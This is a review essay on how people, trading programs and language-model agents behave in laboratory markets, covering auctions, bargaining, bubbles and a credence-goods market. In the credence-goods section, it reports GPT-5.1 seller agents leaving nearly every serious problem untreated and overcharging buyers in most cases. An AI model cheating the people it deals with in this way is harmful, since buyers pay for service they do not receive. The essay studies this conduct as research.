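# People and AI agents in trading games: differences in behaviour and what they imply for markets

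## Trading games and the participants in them

A trading game is a market that researchers run under fixed rules, in a laboratory or computer simulation, knowing what the goods are worth to each player. Economists have run such markets with people since the 1940s and with computer programs since the late 1980s. The newest participants are language-model agents, in which a large language model reads the rules, the market's history and an instruction, then responds with a bid or an offer. Because the games are the same for all participants, researchers can compare how much each kind gains, whether prices are accurate and whether sellers collude.

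The comparison matters outside the laboratory because software already does much of the world's trading. In *Algorithmic trading in experimental markets with human traders*, Bao, Nekrasova and colleagues (2022) surveyed the experiments in which people trade alongside programs. They cite an estimate that programs accounted for more than 70% of US share trading as early as 2011.

The records of a stock exchange contain prices and quantities, but not the most that a buyer would have paid or the least that a seller would have taken. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (Niu and Parsons, 2009) lists this among the limits of field data. In trading games, researchers therefore assign these values themselves. They might tell a buyer that a unit of some unnamed good is worth $10 to her, meaning that they will pay her $10 if she acquires one. She keeps the difference between $10 and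 the price. They might tell a seller that his unit costs him $3, and he keeps whatever he gets above that. This gain is the player's surplus, which equals the value of their goods and money after trading minus the value before.

The economist Vernon Smith set out the theory behind the method in *Experimental economics* (Smith, 1976). He started from the premise that the decisions of suitably motivated people in a laboratory bear on theories of the whole economy. Participants are motivated by the right to claim money from the experimenter. Without that right, Smith remarks, a participant has no more reason to buy than an investor would have to buy Chrysler stock that carried no claim on Chrysler's earnings.

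Software gets no such payment. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), people were paid their surplus from a bargaining game in dollars, while the language models worked from a prompt adapted from the people's instructions. For the models, the prompt has to replace the incentive that money gives people, so the experiment also tests whether they pursue profit at all.

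### A double auction with six traders

Most of the classic experiments use a double auction, in which buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade occurs when the two meet. In the continuous version, anyone can post or accept an offer at any time. The New York Stock Exchange uses a variant of this version. A call market instead collects bids and asks, then clears them together at one price.

The rules of a trading game can affect its results considerably. In 1948 Edward Chamberlin had people meet at random and haggle in pairs. Prices were volatile, and the traders captured only a fraction of the possible surplus. In 1962 Smith made all bids, asks and trades public, and prices quickly approached the level theory predicts. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, treat that change of rules as Smith's key insight.

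A small invented market shows how the theoretical level comes about. Each of six people can trade one unit.

| Buyer | Value | Seller | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | $10 | Rosa | $3 |
| Ben | $8 | Sam | $6 |
| Cleo | $5 | Tom | $9 |

The competitive price is the one at which buyers want as many units as sellers offer. At $7, Anna and Ben want to buy and Rosa and Sam want to sell, so the market balances at two trades. The same is true at any price between $6 and $8. Below $6, Sam won't sell, and at least two buyers compete for Rosa's unit. Above $8, Ben won't buy, and at least two sellers compete to sell to Anna.

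The maximum surplus is the value of the two units to the buyers minus their cost to the sellers: (10 + 8) − (3 + 6) = $9. Prices do not affect this total, because they only divide the gain between buyer and seller. The total is also the same whether Anna buys from Rosa or from Sam.

Efficiency is the surplus that the traders realised, as a percentage of the maximum. Suppose that Cleo buys from Rosa at $4, Ben buys from Sam at $7, and Anna buys from Tom, the only seller left, at $9.50. Everyone makes a profit, but the three trades yield only 2 + 2 + 1 = $5, so efficiency is 5/9, or 56%. If Anna had bought from Rosa and no one else had traded, it would have been 7/9, or 78%. The three trades waste $4 because Tom gave up a unit that cost him $9 and Cleo ended up with one worth $5 to her. Economists call traders like Cleo and Tom extra-marginal because they would not trade at the competitive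 price. Surplus is also lost when traders accept losses or fail to agree on a profitable deal.

Smith's coefficient of convergence, α, measures how far trade prices are from the competitive price, which efficiency does not measure. It is the typical (root-mean-square) distance from the competitive price, as a percentage of that price. With $7 as the reference, the three trades above give an α of 32. If Anna instead buys from Rosa at $9.50 and Ben buys from Sam at $6.50, efficiency is 100%, but α is still 26.

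The competitive price does not account for strategy. When a few players can react to one another, economists use another benchmark, the Nash equilibrium. This is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could gain by changing only their own. For example, two sellers might each choose a high or a low price, with the payoffs that Niu and Parsons use for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each seller earns 3 if both choose the high price and 1 if both choose the low price. If only one chooses the low price, that seller earns 4 and the other earns 0. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose the low price, where a seller who alone switched to the high price would earn 0 instead of 1. But both would earn more if they could keep prices high.

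### The artificial participants

Researchers have put roughly five kinds of program into these markets. Zero-intelligence traders, the simplest, bid at random within a limit that keeps them from trading at a loss. Rule-based traders follow a strategy written in advance. The best known is Todd Kaplan's program, which won a tournament at the Santa Fe Institute in 1990 by waiting while the others negotiated and then trading once the bid and the ask were close.

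Bayesian agents assign a probability to each value that the other players might have. Qian and colleagues' version proposes the trade with the highest expected gain, then rules out every value that the others' acceptances or refusals contradict. Q-learning algorithms start with no strategy and learn by trial and error, updating a table of how much each action has earned in each situation. Language-model agents have no trading strategy written for them either. In the double auction in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026), each GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro agent receives its own value or cost, the best current bid and ask, and the history of all offers, and replies with a price.

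The order is approximate, since some rule-based programs are a little older than the zero-intelligence trader. These programs came out of a course that Shyam Sunder, an accounting scholar and economist, taught at Carnegie Mellon University after the stock market crash of 1987. Newspapers had blamed program trading for the crash, and Sunder doubted that explanation.

### What random bidders achieve

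*The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) gives a first-hand account of twelve students trading in a double auction with assigned values and costs. Prices soon settled in the range of $82 to $86 that theory predicted. Each student then wrote a program to trade in the same market, and prices again reached that range, though they fluctuated more. The students wanted to compete against their teacher, so Sunder and a colleague, Dan Gode, wrote a one-line program. As a seller, it asked a random price between its cost and $200, and as a buyer, it bid a random price between zero and its value. Twelve copies of this program, which had no memory and no objective to maximise, realised about 99% of the possible surplus. This was practically the same as the students had achieved, and Gode and Sunder spent months checking for a bug.

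They published the result in 1993, with five different sets of values and costs. For comparison they also ran random bidders without the limit, which could buy above their value and sell below their cost. Niu and Parsons reprint the mean efficiencies, in per cent:

| Traders | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Market 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, no limit | 90.0 | 90.0 | 76.7 | 48.8 | 86.0 |
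| Random, no losses | 99.9 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 98.2 | 97.1 |
| People | 99.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 90.2 |

The six traders from the invented market show why this works. Anna draws her bids between $0 and $10, so half of them are above $5, where Cleo can never bid. Tom never asks less than $9. High-value buyers and low-cost sellers therefore tend to hold the best offers and trade early, without anyone sorting them. Cleo can still trade with Rosa at a price between $3 and $5, but this happens too rarely to waste much. Sunder and Gode checked this reasoning in a simplified model with one high-value buyer, one low-cost seller and any number of extra-marginal traders. Expected efficiency never fell below about 80%.

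Gode and Sunder called the limit a budget constraint and counted it as part of the market's rules. Gjerstad and Shachat object that no market works like this. The operator of an exchange can stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but doesn't know what the good is worth to her and has no reason to stop her from bidding more than that. The limit therefore describes a trader who refuses to lose money, rather than a rule of the market. The objection seems correct, and the table shows that this refusal adds 49 percentage points in Market 4. Sunder later described the limit as a no-loss condition and a weak form of rationality, so the remaining disagreement is largely about how much the market's rules contribute. The distinction has a practical consequence for language models, because the exchange that Struski and colleagues programmed executes losing offers and the agent has to avoid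 making them.

The random bidders also did worse than people on everything except total surplus. Gjerstad and Shachat found that prices within a trading period had a median standard deviation of 8.53 for random bidders and 1.70 for people. For a program that learned from past bids which prices others would accept, the figure was 1.74, so a modest amount of learning brought the spread close to people's. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed that random bidders' average price is near the competitive price only if supply and demand are about equally steep, and *Time Matters* (2021) gives a flat supply curve as a case where random bidding falls short of human results. To fix this, Cliff designed a trader called ZIP, for "zero intelligence plus", which raises or lowers its profit margin in response to the prices at which others trade. Random bidders also divided the surplus less well than people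 did, since their individual profits were further from the theoretical ones, according to *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021).

High efficiency is thus weak evidence that the traders were clever. If language-model agents realise 95% of the surplus in a double auction, the right comparison is the share that random bidders would realise with the same values and rules, which may well be 98%. The rules still affect efficiency when the traders are modern models. In *Artificial Institutions* (2026), agents from four model families realised 32 percentage points less of the surplus when they bargained in pairs than in a call market.

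Clever strategies can even make a market less efficient. John Rust and the other organisers of the Santa Fe tournament raised the possibility that a shrewd extra-marginal trader could take a deal from a naive trader who should have had it. They also let the more profitable strategies multiply. Niu and Parsons report that Kaplan's program did well while it was one strategy among many, but that efficiency fell once it became the majority. The program waits for others to negotiate, so if every trader used it, nobody would negotiate.

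### Separate markets, mixed markets and delegation

For a long time, experimental economists studied markets of people and computer scientists studied markets of programs, with little contact between the two fields. A report for the British government, *Studies of interactions between human traders and algorithmic trading systems*, noted a surprising lack of work on how people and programs trade with each other. Researchers now commonly use three study designs to answer different questions.

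In separate markets, people and machines each trade only with their own kind. Qian and colleagues had 216 people bargain in groups of three, then replayed the same starting positions with groups of language models and groups of Bayesian agents. Because the values and rules stayed the same, any difference in results must come from the participants. But replacing the whole group changes a player's partners as well as the player. If language models accept nearly every offer from other language models, that doesn't show how people would respond to the same offers. The comparison is even looser when the human data come from an old experiment. Struski and colleagues compare their agents with Smith's 1962 participants, for whom they report the scatter of prices but not efficiency.

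A mixed market puts people and programs in the same auction, so researchers can see who gains at whose expense. Rajarshi Das and others ran one in 2001 with six people and six programs. According to Bao and colleagues, the people earned about 20% less surplus than the programs, and prices approached the competitive level more slowly than in markets of only people or only programs. In *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare* (2023), Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth replaced some of the people in a market with programs that post standing offers. Total welfare rose, and the increase went to the programs.

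Such findings generalize poorly, however. In later experiments that Bao and colleagues review, people beat fast ZIP traders in every condition except the one with equal numbers of people and programs on each side. The causes are also unclear, because people may respond to the machine's trades or merely to knowing that a machine is present. Some researchers separate the two by telling participants that a program might take part and then leaving it out.

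Under delegation, an agent makes trading decisions on a person's behalf. This comes closest to how people would use AI agents in practice, and researchers can see what people choose to hand over and how much of their own character comes through in their instructions. Alex Imas and others had people write prompts for agents that then negotiated for them. Qian and colleagues report that those results varied more than when people negotiated in person.

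When a person delegates trading to an agent, it is hard to tell whether a bad deal was due to the person's prompt or the agent's negotiating, since either can produce the same loss. If people choose whether to delegate, those who do may also differ from those who prefer to trade for themselves, and a simple comparison of their earnings would mix that difference with the effect of the agent. To isolate the effect, the researcher has to assign agents at random, but then the experiment no longer shows who would have wanted one.

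## Gains from trade: how much surplus people and machines obtain

### People and agents in one auction

A team at IBM ran the first mixed market, with six people and six programs (Das, Hanson and colleagues, 2001, *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction*). Half of each group bought and the other half sold. In each session all the programs used the same strategy, either ZIP or MGD. An MGD program estimates how likely the other traders are to accept each possible price, based on recent bids and asks, then names the price with the highest expected gain.

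Both strategies need so little computing that agents running at full speed would have left people almost no chance to trade, so the researchers made the agents sleep between actions. A fast agent slept for about a second unless a new offer or a trade woke it sooner. A slow agent slept for about five seconds, and only a trade could wake it sooner.

*Studies of interactions between human traders and algorithmic trading systems* reports six sessions, four with fast MGD agents, one with fast ZIP agents and one with slow ZIP agents. The people earned less than the agents in all six. On average, the agents obtained 102.6% of what they would have earned if every trade had taken place at the competitive price, and the people obtained 87.6%. A trader can exceed 100% by getting a better price than the competitive one at someone else's expense. In the invented market with a competitive price of $7,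 Anna earns $3 if she buys at that price. If she pays $6, she earns $4, or 133%, and the extra dollar comes out of the seller's profit.

The size of the agents' advantage is less clear. By these percentages, they did 17% better than the people. The average surpluses in the same review, 10,381 for the agents and 7,358 for the people, imply an advantage of 41%, while Foresight Institute's *Software agents make better commodities traders*, a summary of a press report, puts it at 7%. The 17% figure is probably the best guide because it allows for differences in the values and costs that the two groups received, but there were only six sessions.

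The result surprised the IBM team because, in earlier experiments, markets of only people and markets of only agents had both come close to perfect efficiency. Nobody repeated the experiment for ten years. In 2011, De Luca and Cliff had people trade against a newer strategy, Adaptive-Aggressive, which did even better against them than the IBM strategies had (*Human-Agent Auction Interactions*).

The IBM experiment had only one slow session, so it couldn't show whether the agents won because of better strategy or greater speed.

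### The speed trap

In *Speed traps*, Peng, Shachat and colleagues (2023) varied the agents' speed. They had 746 students, nearly all from Wuhan University, trade in 17 versions of one market. Buyers' values and sellers' costs were the same in every version, and split the surplus about equally between the two sides at the competitive price. All the agents used the ZIP algorithm, but the fast ones could post an offer about once a second and the slow ones about once every five seconds.

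In the balanced version, three people and three agents traded on each side, and each person was matched with an agent that had the same values or costs. Fast agents did better than people as buyers, with 29.9% of the surplus against 24.8%, but worse as sellers, with 20.0% against 24.2%. Across both sides, agents took 49.9% and people 49.0%, so the agents no longer had the general advantage that IBM had found. Agents did worse as sellers because the fast ones tended to open each period with asks that were too low, which cost them money and benefited quick buyers. Peng and colleagues estimate that the human buyers' deficit shrank in every period, fast enough to disappear by the eighth and last.

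In the other versions, people filled one side of the market and agents that all ran at the same speed filled the other. Each market had six buyers and either six, two or one sellers. The table gives the percentage of the possible surplus that each kind of trader obtained when everyone on the opposite side was human.

| Market | Role | People | Slow agents | Fast agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six sellers | Seller | 48.7 | 43.5 | 14.3 |
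| Six sellers | Buyer | 50.2 | 53.4 | 17.5 |
| Two sellers | Seller | 61.2 | 62.3 | 25.0 |
| Two sellers | Buyer | 37.1 | 41.5 | 4.7 |
| One seller | Seller | 76.2 | 86.0 | 33.3 |
| One seller | Buyer | 18.3 | 17.4 | 2.0 |

The differences between people and slow agents could be due to chance. The fast agents did far worse than both in every row. A fast agent with a monopoly obtained a third of the surplus. In theory, a monopolist in this market should get 89%, and even six competing sellers should get half.

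Suppose that Rosa, Sam and Tom, the sellers in the invented market, are fast ZIP agents, and that the three buyers are people. Rosa asks $8. Before the buyers decide, Sam asks for less, and a second later Rosa undercuts Sam. Nobody has accepted yet, which the program treats as a sign that prices are too high, so it cuts the sellers' profit margins again. The buyers get a better price just by waiting, and Anna accepts when Rosa gets down to $4. That sale lowers the other sellers' price expectations, and Ben buys from Sam at $6.25.

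The right two units have been traded, so the market is efficient and the total surplus is still $9. But Rosa and Sam receive only $1.25 of it, or 14%, the same share that the six fast sellers obtained in the experiment. At a price of $7 they would have received $5, or 56%. Prices stop falling only because a ZIP agent never trades at a loss, so each seller ends up selling close to its own cost. Peng and colleagues compare this to first-degree price discrimination, in which a monopolist charges each customer the most that the customer would pay, although here the buyers paid each seller close to the least it would accept.

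The trap arises only when one side concedes faster than the other. In the balanced market, fast buyers raised their bids as quickly as fast sellers lowered their asks, so the agents' offers met in the middle. About 36% of trades in that market were between two agents, compared with the 25% predicted by theory.

Peng and colleagues offer a related explanation, which they present as speculation. Fast agents on one side build up a long queue of unfilled offers, and prices tend to move against the side with the longer queue. However, the fast agents also learned from rejected offers, while the slow ones did not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of speed. An agent that posts offers every second and ignores rejections might avoid the adverse price movement, but the experiment didn't include one.

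When six fast agents bought from six people, the human sellers' extra profit fell by about half over the eight periods. In simulations without people, Peng and colleagues set a single slow seller against fast buyers. The slow seller got a higher average price than a fast seller did (345 against 307), but it sold fewer units and ended up with slightly less of the surplus.

Total surplus does not show that the agents earned almost nothing in some versions of the market, because efficiency was above 94% in all of them. Such high efficiency is not very surprising, since random bidders reach about 99% in some double auctions.

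### Bargaining over chips

In Qian and colleagues' bargaining game, players take turns, so reacting quickly doesn't help. Three players each start with 10 chips of every colour, and a game has two, three or four colours. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. For every other colour, each player has a private value drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00. Players know this range and can see how many chips the others hold, but not how much the others value them.

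Each player makes three proposals, so a game has nine. A proposal offers some chips of one colour for some of another. The other two players then accept or refuse without seeing each other's answer, and if both accept, one of them is picked at random to trade.

The 216 people, recruited online in the United States, each played two games, for a total of 144 games and 1,296 proposals. Each person received $4 plus their surplus from one of their two games. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro (both from May 2024) and the Bayesian agents then played from the same starting positions.

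Suppose that Dana values a blue chip at $0.20 and Eli values it at $0.90. Every blue chip that moves from Dana to Eli then creates $0.70 of surplus, and the green chips that Eli pays decide who gets it. Dana could offer six blue chips in several ways:

| Dana asks for | Dana gains | Eli gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 green | $0.30 | $3.90 | $4.20 |
| 6 green | $1.80 | $2.40 | $4.20 |
| 10 green | $3.80 | $0.40 | $4.20 |

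In the second row, for example, Dana gives up chips worth 6 × $0.20 = $1.20 to her and receives chips worth 6 × $0.50 = $3.00. The third offer is the best for Dana but the riskiest, because she doesn't know Eli's value. If his value were $0.80 instead of $0.90, Eli would lose 20 cents by accepting and should refuse.

Qian and colleagues measured each group's surplus against an optimum, the highest total that someone who knew every value could reach without leaving any player worse off. It is an upper limit, and players who have to guess each other's values can't be expected to reach it. The average shares, in per cent, were as follows:

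| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 59 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 69 | 62 | 54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42 | 42 | 37 |
| Bayesian agents | 74 | 80 | 73 |

The differences between people and GPT-4o are small enough to be due to chance. Gemini 1.5 Pro performed much worse than both, so the results don't show that language models in general match people. A more elaborate prompt, which asked the model to draw up several proposals and then choose among them, made little difference to either model.

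GPT-4o reached the human level in a different way. The next table shows how much the average proposal in the three-colour game would have earned the proposer, and how many chips the proposer offered for each chip requested.

| Players | Gain if accepted: accepted proposals | Gain if accepted: refused proposals | Chips offered per chip requested: accepted | Chips offered per chip requested: refused |
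|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $1.21 | $1.83 | 1.04 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | $0.44 | $0.35 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $0.33 | $0.53 | 1.39 | 1.08 |
| Bayesian agents | $3.17 | $3.39 | 0.94 | 0.78 |

People mostly proposed trades close to one chip for one chip, like Dana's second offer. GPT-4o agents' trades were more like her first, and Bayesian agents asked for the most value. Qian and colleagues don't give acceptance percentages, but they report that language models usually accepted each other's proposals, people turned each other down more often, and Bayesian agents' proposals frequently failed.

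The Bayesian agents earned the most despite their many failed proposals. A refusal uses up only one turn, and it rules out some of the values that the others might have, so the next proposal is better aimed. The responders were also Bayesian agents, which accept any trade that leaves them better off, even by a cent. People might reject some of these trades as unfair, because they can see when someone wants ten chips for six, even though they can't see how much the proposer stands to gain.

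GPT-4o agents agreed to trades easily, and often committed their chips too early. Qian and colleagues looked for trades that blocked a better one later. In one game, a player gave up nine red chips for nine blue ones and gained $1.80. On the next turn, another player offered ten blue chips for ten red, which would have been worth $2.00, but the first player had only one red chip left.

Qian and colleagues suggest that the models concede because their training rewarded cooperative, agreeable conversation. That may be right, but some of the apparent generosity could be poor arithmetic. The models proposed trades at a loss, although their instructions were to make as much money as possible and never to propose such trades. People's screens calculated what their chips would be worth after a proposed trade, whereas the models' basic prompt explained how to calculate the gain but left the calculation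 to them. By contrast, two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, offered one chip for one chip about 90% of the time, which seldom lost them money and never made them much.

None of the groups mixed people with machines, so it is unknown how GPT-4o agents would do against a person or a Bayesian agent.

### Sellers who know more than their buyers

A newer model shows little sign of generosity in a market where it can cheat. Car repair is an everyday example, because the customer doesn't know what is wrong with the car and may not be able to tell afterwards whether the mechanic replaced the part on the bill. Economists call such services credence goods.

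*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates a credence goods market with GPT-5.1 agents, four as sellers and four as buyers. Each buyer has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and only the sellers can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and solves small problems. An expensive one costs 6 and solves both kinds. Solving the problem is worth 10 to the buyer. Each seller posts a price for each treatment, and each buyer then picks a seller or stays out of the market and receives 1.6.

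A seller can cheat by giving the cheap treatment to a buyer with a big problem (undertreatment), giving the expensive one to a buyer with a small problem (overtreatment), or giving the cheap one and charging for the expensive one (overcharging).

Erlei and Meub compared 15 simulated markets per condition, each lasting 16 rounds, with Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter's 2011 results for people under almost the same rules. These averages are for the least regulated version, where buyers can't recognise a seller from one round to the next or check which treatment they received. The GPT-5.1 agents had no instructions about whose interests to serve.

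| | People | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total income of the eight players per round | 14.28 | 14.60 |
| Profit per seller | 2.36 | 2.04 |
| Profit per buyer | 1.21 | 1.61 |
| Price paid | 5.35 | 4.66 |
| Undertreatment of big problems | 73% | 99.8% |
| Overcharging | 79% | 62% |
| Buyers per active seller | 1.5 | 3.0 |

Total surplus was nearly the same in the human and GPT-5.1 markets, but sellers and buyers behaved differently. Human sellers often cheated, while GPT-5.1 sellers left almost every big problem unsolved. Human buyers spread out across sellers, whereas GPT-5.1 buyers concentrated on the cheapest ones.

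The totals also match partly by accident. A seller without a customer received 1.6 for the round in the human experiment but nothing in the simulation. Since 53% of the human sellers had no customer in a given round, these payments make up about 3.4 of the people's total of 14.28. For the same reason, the efficiency figures of 13% for people and 47% for the agents start from different baselines and are not comparable.

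The agents' total is higher than their conduct should allow. If sellers leave every big problem unsolved, the eight players can expect at most 12 per round in total. The most likely explanation is that fewer than half of the simulated buyers happened to have a big problem. If so, comparing incomes across the other conditions is also risky. The rates of cheating are more reliable evidence because they don't depend on how many big problems came up.

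The rules that reduced undertreatment by people had almost no effect on GPT-5.1. When buyers could verify which treatment they had received, so that sellers had to charge the price of that treatment, undertreatment by people fell from 73% to 53%. It fell to 36% when buyers could also recognise sellers they had dealt with before. For GPT-5.1, it stayed at 99% or more under both sets of rules.

Part of the reason is that buyers looked at how high the prices were and ignored the incentives they gave the seller. In a set of single-round markets with verifiable treatment, sellers without a special objective asked an average of 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. After costs, they would earn 2 on the cheap treatment and 1 on the expensive one, so a seller who wants money will always use the cheap one. A buyer then pays 4 for an even chance of a solution worth 10, for an average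 gain of 1. Every buyer entered the market, although staying out would have paid 1.6.

### When only one side concedes

A market in which all the traders concede can produce the same surplus as one in which they all drive a hard bargain. Suppose that after Dana offers her blue chips, Eli offers six red chips, which are worth $0.20 each to him and $0.90 each to her. A player who concedes asks for 3 green chips, and one who drives a hard bargain asks for 10. If the other player accepts any profitable offer, both trades happen in either market and together create $8.40.

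| Dana | Eli | Dana's total gain | Eli's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concedes | Concedes | $4.20 | $4.20 |
| Hard bargain | Hard bargain | $4.20 | $4.20 |
| Concedes | Hard bargain | $0.70 | $7.70 |

In the first two rows, each player gets back on one turn what they give away on the other. An experimenter who ran only those two markets would find equal totals and profits and might conclude that the two kinds of trader were equally good. In the third row, Dana receives 8% of the surplus. If she were an agent negotiating for someone, that person would bear the loss.

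Eli does better in the example than he would in a real game, because hard offers often fail when the proposer has misjudged the other player's values. The Bayesian agents in the chip game still did well with hard offers, and would presumably do even better against partners who also made them generous offers.

The speed trap is the closest of these experiments to a real test of the third row, although its agents were rule-based. Fast buyers who faced a single human seller kept 2% of the surplus, and the seller took 97%. None of these experiments ran a comparable test with language models, so any estimate of how much GPT-4o would lose to a determined human bargainer is a guess. Qian and colleagues expect people to bargain harder with a model once they recognise that it concedes.

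How much a model concedes also depends on the objective it is given. When Erlei and Meub instructed the GPT-5.1 sellers to maximise the joint payoff of seller and buyer, undertreatment in the least regulated market dropped from nearly 100% to 6%. But these sellers charged so little that they lost 0.8 per round on average, while each buyer gained 6.2. Sellers instructed to consider only fairness between themselves and the buyer undertreated in 2% of cases and roughly broke even.

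## Price bubbles in markets of people and of language models

In the auctions and bargaining games above, a good was worth more to some players than to others, so trade created surplus. In an experimental asset market, a share pays the same dividends to whoever owns it, so one player's gain from trading is another's loss, and trade creates no surplus on average. Researchers instead measure how close the price stays to fundamental value, the price that the share's expected future payments justify. A bubble is a lasting rise well above that value, usually followed by a fall.

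A design from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) makes fundamental value easy to calculate. Each player starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. At the end of every round, each share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1, with equal probability, and cash earns 5% interest. After the last round, the experimenter buys back all shares at 14 each. The average dividend is 0.7, so the fundamental value is 0.7/0.05 = 14. At that price, a share earns 5% a round on average, the same as cash, and its owner gets the 14 back at the end.

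Suppose Maya buys a share at 28 with ten rounds to go and keeps it until the end. She can expect to finish with 22.80, made up of 14 from the buyback and 8.80 from dividends and the interest on them. If she had kept the 28 in cash, it would have grown to 45.61, twice as much. The ratio would be the same for any number of remaining rounds.

Buying at 28 therefore only makes sense if Maya can resell at a higher price. To break even after one round she needs 28.70, because her 28 would have grown to 29.40 as cash and the share pays 0.70 on average. The next buyer then needs 29.44, and so on. Everyone knows the price cannot keep rising, because the last owner gets 14.

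People buy at such prices even when they know how the dividends work. Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams showed this in 1988, in experiments that produced bubbles and crashes. In the standard version of their market, fundamental value falls every round because fewer dividends remain, and Kirchler, Huber and Stöckl (2012) identified confusion about this value as a major cause of bubbles. The Caltech buyback keeps the value at 14 throughout, which should remove some of the confusion. Inexperience doesn't fully explain bubbles either. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2024) cites experiments in which finance professionals produced bubbles, and others in which trading experience did not eliminate them.

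### Twenty copies of one model

Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran the Caltech market for 30 rounds in *LLM Trading*, later retitled *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*. It was a call market, which cleared each round at the price at which the most shares changed hands. The people, who traded in 19 markets, were a mixture of Caltech students, Caltech staff and online participants. The language models traded in groups of 20 copies of the same model. Each copy received instructions that mirrored the human ones and kept its own notes from round to round.

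The table shows the mean squared deviation of the price from 14. The last column gives its square root, which is a typical distance from 14 and easier to interpret.

| Traders | Mean squared deviation | Typical distance from 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Mistral Large | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| Grok-2 | 17.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.4 | 5.1 |
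| People | 429.8 | 20.7 |

The human figure is based on the average price across the 19 markets. Averaging flattens peaks that came at different times, so prices in individual human markets must have strayed at least this far on average.

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o priced the share as textbook theory predicts. Grok-2's markets had a recognisable bubble and crash, and Mistral Large's had a smaller one. In GPT-3.5's markets the price kept rising and never crashed, which also happened in a few human markets. In Gemini 1.5 Pro's markets the price fell well below 14 before recovering. That isn't rational either, since a share bought for less than 14 earns more than cash does in interest.

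Henning and colleagues also put four copies of each model into one market of 24 traders. The price stayed near 14 in two of the three runs, and the third produced a bubble with a lower peak than those in the human markets. The initial cash and shares are worth 156 and grow by 5% a round, so a player who never traded would expect to finish with about 674. The six models' averages ranged from 669 for Grok-2 to 690 for Mistral Large, only about 2% better than not trading. GPT-4o, which had priced the share accurately on its own, finished slightly behind GPT-3.5.

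Trading strategies varied less among the models than among people. This is expected, because copies of a model start with the same prompt and portfolio and differ only through the randomness in their answers and what then happens to them in the market. Most of the models also forecast the next price more accurately than people did, but this finding is weaker than it sounds because a price that hardly moves is easy to forecast.

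### Newer models trading the same asset

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, used the same dividends, interest and buyback over 20 rounds. They tested fourteen models, most newer than Henning and colleagues' six. Averaged across models, the price rose above 14 in the early rounds, peaked and fell back, and trading was heaviest near the peak.

That average combines very different markets. The squared deviation was below 0.4 for six of the fourteen models, including DeepSeek V3 and two versions of Qwen, and above 18 for another six. It reached 106 for GPT-4o mini and 114 for Llama 3.1 70B, but was only 0.05 for the next version of Llama, Llama 3.3 70B.

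A squared deviation of 114 corresponds to a typical distance of 10.7, about half of what Henning and colleagues measured for people. Ouyang and Sui ran no human markets. Their claim that their agents replicate classic experimental findings refers to the pattern of the results, not the size of the bubbles. For example, an excess of bids over offers predicted a price rise in the next round, as it had in 1988, and trading increased when the agents' forecasts diverged.

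Individual agents clearly extrapolated. After a 10% price rise, they raised their forecast of growth over the next ten rounds by about 4 to 6 percentage points, even though the prompt told them that the share was always worth exactly 14. The evidence for a disposition effect, the habit of selling winners too early and keeping losers too long, is less convincing. Agents were 2 to 5 percentage points more likely to be net sellers when the price was above what they had paid. But Ouyang and Sui set the purchase price of the initial shares at 14, so for an agent that hadn't bought any more, a "gain" meant that the price was above fundamental value and selling was the right decision.

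They also used another language model to score the agents' written reasoning. When the price was above 14, agents wrote more about following the trend and about buying an overpriced share to resell it. So at least some of them were buying shares they had identified as overpriced, as Maya does at 28.

### What a prompt can do to the price

Ouyang and Sui then added instructions to every agent's prompt that encouraged or discouraged a particular way of thinking. They present the results as changes in the agents' heuristics, but the figures are almost certainly average market prices, because they range from 14 to 23 and heuristic scores range from 0 to 1. Without the extra instructions, the figure was 16.96.

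| Way of thinking | Encouraged | Discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| "This time is different" | 22.53 | 14.91 |
| Following momentum | 22.28 | 15.44 |
| Buying to resell at a higher price | 22.02 | 15.44 |
| Extrapolating past prices | 20.15 | 14.73 |
| Herding | 17.06 | 16.46 |
| Loss aversion | 14.09 | 16.80 |

As expected, agents chase trends when told to. Discouraging extrapolation removed about three quarters of the overpricing (right-hand column), and encouraging loss aversion removed even more. Instructions about herding (copying earlier traders instead of using one's own information) made no clear difference.

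Lopez-Lira found that GPT-4o agents in a simulated stock market also followed their instructions closely. Each agent had a short role description, such as a value investor, a momentum trader or an optimist who believes that high dividends are much more likely than stated. The agents took prices and dividends into account, but kept to their assigned strategy even when it lost money. Lopez-Lira concludes that language models aim to follow instructions and do not inherently maximise profit.

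In that market, a share had a fundamental value of 28. When trading started at 14, the price rose towards 28 within 15 rounds, but when it started at 56, the price stayed far above 28. Lopez-Lira interprets this as a sign that the agents correct underpricing better than overpricing. A simpler explanation is that two of the eight agents were optimists and none were pessimists. The optimists would value a share at 40 to 44 based on the beliefs in their prompt, so they would keep buying at prices well above 28. The market also had no buyback at 28 to pull the price down, and its rules did not allow short selling, which would have let the other agents bet against the optimists.

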